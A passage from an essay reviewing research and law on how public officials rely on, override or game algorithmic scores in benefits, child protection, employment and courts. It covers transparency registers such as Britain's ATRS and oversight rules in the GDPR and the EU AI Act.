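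In Wisconsin, staff used similar knowledge to influence the result. They probably acted differently from Allegheny's staff because they had discretion over different things. Most of the Wisconsin staff interviewed said they had to use the foster care placement that CANS recommended, but they filled in the questionnaire themselves. Allegheny's staff could reject a score, but most of its inputs came from administrative records that they could not alter much without making their own reports less accurate. Officials who learn how a score works will presumably use that knowledge wherever they have discretion. The Colombian municipalities fit the same pattern.

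The Allegheny evidence also weakens the case for keeping a model's logic secret. Without an explanation, workers still experimented with the inputs and sometimes guessed wrong about how the model worked. The county might have done better to explain the model and check a sample of reports for missing relatives, though no study has compared the two approaches.

### Trusting someone else to understand

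Other officials trust a system because they believe somebody is checking it. *Of rules and trust* (Galdames, 2023), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with staff at different levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. Officials who felt more accountable viewed the algorithms more favourably, although Galdames had expected them to be warier. Their trust seemed to rest on strict audits and evaluations rather than on an understanding of the algorithms.

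This is a sensible division of labour if the audits are good. Auditors can evaluate a model's accuracy across thousands of cases, which few caseworkers could do. But auditors who find the software in the painter's benefits office accurate overall will not learn that his sister's letter explains the two deposits. Only someone reading his file can notice that, and a caseworker who trusts the auditors may be less likely to look.

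In some agencies there may be nobody who understands the system. Huyskes, in *The Machinery of Government*, studied automation in Italian public administration from 2022 to 2024 through 14 interviews, observation at seven events, and documents released under freedom of information law. Huyskes argues that institutions make systems opaque, even when the technology is simple, and gives six reasons:

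- legal exceptions that let agencies refuse requests for information
- officials' lack of awareness and technical skill
- dependence on private suppliers
- the absence of a strategy for governing the systems
- fear of being held accountable for errors
- bureaucratic resistance to change

Most of the Italian systems used basic formulas and coded rules, which an agency could explain fairly easily. Yet one large government body answered a request about an algorithm by saying that it used no algorithms, "only computer systems". An official at the data protection authority said that many administrations buy software without realising that it contains an algorithm. The official also suspected that some agencies refuse to release their privacy assessments because they never carried them out.

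Huyskes had helped lead a digital rights organisation that sent many of the information requests. Only 14 of the 35 people Huyskes identified agreed to take part, and several of the strongest claims come from a single official. Still, the finding about awareness matters for disclosure, because an agency can't explain to its caseworkers a calculation it doesn't know it is using.

### Why officials may understate deference

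Some officials can't report deferring to an algorithm because they don't know that one produced the figure on their screen. Others may misjudge their own behaviour. The only person Snow classified as deferring said early in the interview that even five flags would not guide her decision. She then considered an invented case in which the tool raised five flags about a child she had met and had no worries about. She said she would investigate immediately because five flags were "very significant".

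Snow notes that she may simply have been cautious, as people in child protection tend to be. Clearer evidence would be a practitioner who dropped a case she was worried about because the score was low, and no one described doing that. But such cases are also the least likely to come up in an interview, because someone who never looked closely at a low-scoring family has no decision to remember.

Officials also have reasons to deny deferring to an algorithm. One practitioner in Snow's study said that staff had been told not to base decisions solely on the tool, so admitting that they did would have meant admitting they had broken instructions. The tools' designers had arranged the interviews, which may have made participants more guarded, despite a promise of anonymity.

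Observation avoids some of these problems but creates others. Kawakami and colleagues asked workers to think aloud as they made their decisions, which probably made them consider each report more carefully than usual. The researchers watched call screeners take 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the tool. That is too few to show how screeners use it when they are busy and unobserved.

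An official can also describe her work honestly and still miss the algorithm's influence on it. The Dane County judge, for example, could have truthfully told an interviewer that she nearly always made up her own mind, even though the advice changed the outcome for dozens of defendants.

Self-reports can also err in the other direction, because officials who dislike a system may exaggerate how much it constrains them, especially after a bad decision. A lawyer told Huyskes that Italian administrations use the system to hide what might look like human error. An official who says the computer left her no choice may be describing real pressure or avoiding blame for her own choice.

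## Disclosure to the public and the rules that require it

An official can blame the computer more easily when nobody outside the agency knows that the software only gives advice. Public disclosure could remove that excuse. But an entry in a public algorithm register will change what a benefits caseworker does only if someone reads it and questions the city, and if the caseworker expects those questions to reach her. Psychologists have often tested how people behave when they expect to justify a decision. Researchers have much less often studied whether publishing an algorithm makes officials expect to justify theirs.

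### Accountability for accuracy, speed or results

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's report to NASA. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what the students would have to justify. Students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Expecting to justify something narrower, such as how fast they responded, did not improve their performance in the same way.

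The benefits office could therefore hold its caseworkers to account and gain nothing. They will work faster if the team leader asks how many files each of them closed, and avoid overrides if she asks only about those. To reproduce what helped the students, she would have to ask whether the caseworkers' decisions were right, including when they followed a flag.

Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so expecting to be questioned is a large change for them. Officials may be more like the pilots in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, whose behavior did not change significantly when they were asked to account for it. The pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. When pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been there. A caseworker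 who has to explain a referral months later could make the same mistake in good faith.

Accountability may help most when the software is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but that difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The sample was small, and an agency is unlikely to buy software that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether accountability would help a caseworker catch the occasional errors of a more reliable system.

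*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a much larger experiment, a ten-month tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, for their reasoning, for both, or for neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but accountability for reasoning did more to make people share useful knowledge.

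The benefits office could not easily copy the tournament, because forecasters eventually learn what happened, while the office learns whether a flag was right only if investigators look into it. If the team leader judged caseworkers by known results, they could raise their scores by referring only the most obvious cases, because nobody would count the frauds they let through. Judging their reasoning would avoid this problem, but the team leader would have to read the files herself.

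### Blame in a Swiss employment service

A field experiment by Arni and Körtner suggests that accountability to a supervisor can lead officials to direct their effort at the wrong people. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers saw a prediction of how long a jobseeker would stay unemployed in a randomly selected half of their cases. The final sample covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers. The canton had intended caseworkers to concentrate on people at risk of long-term unemployment, but seeing the prediction instead made them more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people who had good prospects. Those people left unemployment sooner.

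Arni and Körtner explain this by what a prediction lets supervisors infer. Without one, a supervisor who sees that a jobseeker is still unemployed after 150 days can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. The caseworker looks at fault if the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment, but has nothing to explain if it predicted 400. She can therefore best protect herself by working on cases where the prediction is short and she has a real chance of meeting it.

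The results fit this account in two ways. The effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not put more effort into the people they thought would find work quickly, so the result does not reflect a general preference for easy cases. However, the experiment varied whether caseworkers saw the prediction, not whether supervisors could, so the role of blame is an inference from a model. Hiding the predictions from a random half of the supervisors would test it directly.

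In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation protects the official who follows it. In Fribourg, the prediction seems to have reduced caseworkers' protection, because it gave supervisors a standard to hold them to. An agency that shows scores to outsiders should therefore consider what they will compare the scores with. For example, if the city published how often each office departed from the flags, managers might push an unusual office toward the average, even if its caseworkers had been right.

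### Accountability and stereotypes

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat tested whether accountability also reduces selective adherence. They repeated their experiment on the three teachers, but randomly assigned some participants to be accountable before they decided. They expected these participants to be less inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

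The two researchers do not appear to have published the results. The conference abstract gives only the design and the hypothesis. In 2024 they still listed accountability among the remedies that others should test, and IUCC's *Saar Alon Barkat*, a list of Alon-Barkat's recent work that runs into 2026, contains no report of the experiment. The experiment therefore can't be cited as evidence on whether accountability works.

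Disclosure may help, since Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify the grades they gave relied less on ethnic stereotypes. But the effect probably depends on whom the caseworker answers to. An equality body gives a caseworker reason to recheck a flag on someone with a foreign surname, while a minister campaigning against benefit fraud may give them reason to leave the flag unquestioned.

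Officials may also misjudge what the public will blame them for. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the common worry that people punish a decision-maker who departs from an algorithm's advice and excuse one who follows it. Their survey experiments about American judges supported neither claim. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) likewise found that citizens held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Citizens assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself, which could tempt agencies to buy software instead. On this evidence, blaming the computer does not persuade the public, though it may still persuade a team leader, whose opinion affects the caseworker much more.

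### The British standard and the Dutch register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool it uses. The government launched it in November 2021. Each record has a short non-technical part for general readers and a longer part with technical details. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a record for its model for Universal Credit advances.

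Publication was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must comply. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the duty covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or that interact directly with the public. One example in government guidance is a score that helps a department determine eligibility for benefits. The duty applies to all government departments, and to other central bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. For the rest of the public sector, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard. A British city that ran the painter's benefits office could therefore decline to publish anything.

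The government applied the standard to departments in phases from March 2024 and asked each organisation to map its own tools, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that compliance is now also one of the conditions on departments' digital spending. This gives finance staff a reason to care about the standard even if the public doesn't read the records.

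Departments promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that they did so, with 125 records published. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tools there are, and a department can only record what it recognises as an algorithm. Under the same commitment, the Italian body that told Huyskes's organisation it had "only computer systems" would have published no records and reported full compliance.

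The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies use it to describe a system's purpose, data and legal basis, and people's role in the decision. The register includes simple systems that follow fixed rules, while the British duty concerns "complex algorithms", so a points formula for scoring the painter might appear only in the Dutch register. When the Dutch register started, public bodies had no general legal duty to publish in it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the register contained only 5 per cent of the AI systems it had identified in central government.

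A legal duty does not guarantee useful entries either. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found many of the statements hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). When a statement is hard to find, the agency's staff have little reason to expect questions about it.

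### What British police expected

Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, interviewed ten people from British police organisations and six from companies that work with them. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, when the standard was still a draft.

Most interviewees saw some benefit in publishing. They hoped that openness would increase public trust, which matters especially in Britain because the police claim to work by public consent. Several also thought that forces could learn from one another's records and avoid paying twice for the same tool, and that filling in the template might make staff think harder about possible harm. One interviewee doubted that the template would achieve this without further oversight.

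The interviewees worried mostly about how outsiders would read the records. One feared that 60 per cent accuracy "doesn't sound very good at all", although the existing method might be worse. Another expected more freedom of information requests, because people could learn enough from a record to be alarmed but not enough to be reassured. Interviewees also mentioned that the template would take time to complete and that suppliers guard their trade secrets.

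Some thought that criminals could exploit a published tool. Some police forces use software to predict whether they can solve a case, and one commercial interviewee suggested that an offender who knew its few inputs could be careful about that evidence. The same person thought this unlikely in domestic abuse cases, where emotions run too high for such planning. Nobody seems to have mentioned gaming by people inside government, who learn the formula and adjust the inputs. There is better evidence for this kind of gaming, which apparently happened in Colombia.

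Zilka and colleagues note that interview volunteers may have been unusually favourable to transparency, and that the sample may not reflect chief officers' views. The interviews also concern what police staff thought a record would do, so they do not show whether any officer treated a suspect or victim differently once a record existed.

### Nobody has counted the decisions

None of the research discussed here compares officials' decisions in individual cases before and after their agency published an algorithm. The accountability experiments concern people who knew that someone would question them personally, and the studies of registers concern compliance and opinion. When the British policy appeared, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, thought it was too early to judge the mandate (UKAuthority, *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*).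 Departments have published more records since then, but that does not show whether their staff act differently.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of visibility. Just before an election, American bail judges more often followed recommendations to detain, and Colombian poverty scores bunched at the cutoff after officials learned the formula. But voters were watching the judges themselves, and the Colombian officials knew how to change the scores. A register entry that describes a system in general terms doesn't let voters watch individual officials or show officials how to change a result.

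Britain's phased introduction would allow a better test. Suppose two departments use similar fraud scores, and one publishes its record six months before the other. In those six months, caseworkers' overrides rise from 10 to 14 per cent of flags in the first department and from 10 to 12 per cent in the second. The first department would probably have seen the same rise as the second if it had not published, so the estimated effect of publication is 2 percentage points. Researchers would then need to investigate a random sample of files in both departments to find out whether the additional overrides were right.

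Even with this design, if caseworkers behaved differently, the cause could be the work of preparing the record rather than the public's ability to read it. Before publishing, a department has to find out what the tool does, who uses it and what could go wrong, and managers may retrain staff or change the cutoff as a result. A department could get the same benefit from an internal review without publishing anything.

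### European rules and the behaviour they depend on

Two European laws give officials a role in controlling algorithms. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets further requirements for high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The invented office's software would probably count as high-risk if it learned its weights from old files, but a formula written entirely by people might fall outside the Act.

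| Provision | What it requires | What must be true of officials for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | With some exceptions, no significant decision by automated means alone | A person in the process adds real judgment |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Information helps officials tell good advice from bad |
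| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers make effective human oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias and the ability to override | Officials who know about the bias can resist it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Agencies assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Officials use their authority to disagree |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Agencies explain, on request, the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | Officials know what influenced them |

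The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. Officials could have worked under these duties for a few months at most by the end of 2026, so evidence about the duties has to come from elsewhere.

Article 14 is unusual because it addresses a psychological tendency, requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. In Skitka's training experiment, awareness of this tendency helped students resist the aid's wrong directives but did not help them notice events the aid missed. If caseworkers respond the same way, Article 14 could protect some people who are wrongly flagged but would do little about fraudulent applications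 that the software never flagged.

Article 13 depends on a stronger assumption, that explanations help people reject bad advice, and experiments have not shown that they reliably do. Article 26 addresses a more practical obstacle, which is that staff may lack the authority or support to override a recommendation. The Allegheny hotline staff could check a family's records and ask a supervisor to approve an override, and they rejected many wrong flags. An agency that gives its staff authority but only three minutes per file would satisfy part of the article and probably see little benefit. The article's effect depends largely on whether regulators count time as part of the required "support".

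Under Article 86, the painter could ask what role the software played in a decision that significantly affected him. Stopping his benefit would count as such a decision, but it is doubtful that a referral to investigators would. The right could make the caseworker more careful, because she might have to defend following the flag as well as overriding it. But she may not know how much the score influenced her and, like the pilots, might sincerely describe evidence she never looked at.

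### When does a person's involvement count?

Green points out that an agency could satisfy the letter of a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Regulators have tried to close this loophole. Under the British data protection regulator's guidance, for example, a decision still counts as automated if a person has merely "rubberstamped" it.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. If courts apply the same test to public agencies, the legal status of a fraud score would depend on what caseworkers do with it, and software that is lawful in an office where they read the files could be unlawful where they don't.

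Courts would then need a way to measure reliance. Very frequent agreement with the software, which some official guidance treats as a warning sign, is a poor measure, because the Dane County judge matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when she couldn't see it. A minimum override rate would be worse, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting a few flags at random. Records of which documents caseworkers opened would be better evidence, but collecting them would mean monitoring staff closely.

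In *Automation Bias in Public Administration*, Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich (2024) draw on law and psychology to argue that lawyers wrongly divide decisions into automated and human ones. An official who relies too heavily on a system's proposal may barely engage with the case, yet the law still treats the decision as hers. Automation bias can leave errors undetected and, in the worst case, make decisions worse than they would have been without the system. Ruschemeier and Hondrich conclude that EU and national law do not deal adequately with this risk.

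Their criticism of the legal categories is convincing because reliance is a matter of degree. Studies of public officials give less support to their concern about excessive deference. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment, Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm less often than they followed consultants, and many American judges override more than half of the recommendations they receive. A law that addressed only deference would not cover officials who ignore good advice or follow only the advice that suits them.

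### Green's case against human oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that officials should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

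Green mainly objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They judge an algorithm's accuracy badly, so their overrides tend to make decisions worse, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. He also finds it contradictory that agencies usually buy an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

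He argues that oversight policies also do harm, because they make a poor system look safe and shift the blame to the people who use it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him wrongly. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such a tool.

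Green also cites the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* as an example. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS, as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required that the score come with a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, a better safeguard than a judge's discretion is needed.

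He proposes to move the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. This would be a much stronger form of disclosure than a register, since a British department that completes an ATRS record informs the public about a tool but does not need permission to use it.

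### The case for keeping discretion

The contradiction that Green sees in oversight is less serious when the official has information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the software is right in 80 of 100 files and a caseworker working alone would be right in 70. If she overrides the software in only eight files, each because of a letter or phone note it cannot process, and is right in seven of them, together they are right in 86. She is a useful check on the software even though she is less accurate overall, as long as she overrides it only where she knows something it doesn't.

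Real officials vary in whether they show that restraint. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not, but the Dane County judge did better than the algorithm would have alone, and the Allegheny hotline staff resisted many wrong scores. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to his general claim that oversight fails. The Dane County trial, whose results appeared after he wrote, suggests that it is not the only one. His claim is therefore too strong, but the variation supports his demand that each agency test its own arrangement.

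Such a test is difficult to complete before approval, because caseworkers are not yet using the system. The agency could run a limited pilot in which it shows the score in a random half of files, investigates a sample from both halves, and brings the results to the public review. It would have to repeat the comparison later, because officials may defer to the software more once they are used to it.

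Discretion also serves purposes besides accuracy. Green accepts that officials need it to respond to individual circumstances, and that no objective formula can set the right balance between consistent rules and flexible judgment. If an algorithm leaves out something essential, he would have the agency add it or stop using the algorithm. That is reasonable for foreseeable considerations. Virginia, for example, could have decided openly whether youth should count for or against a defendant, instead of leaving each judge to override the score. But no agency can list in advance everything that might explain two deposits of 400 euros, so it would still need an official with the time and authority to act on the sister's letter, even after the public had approved the software.
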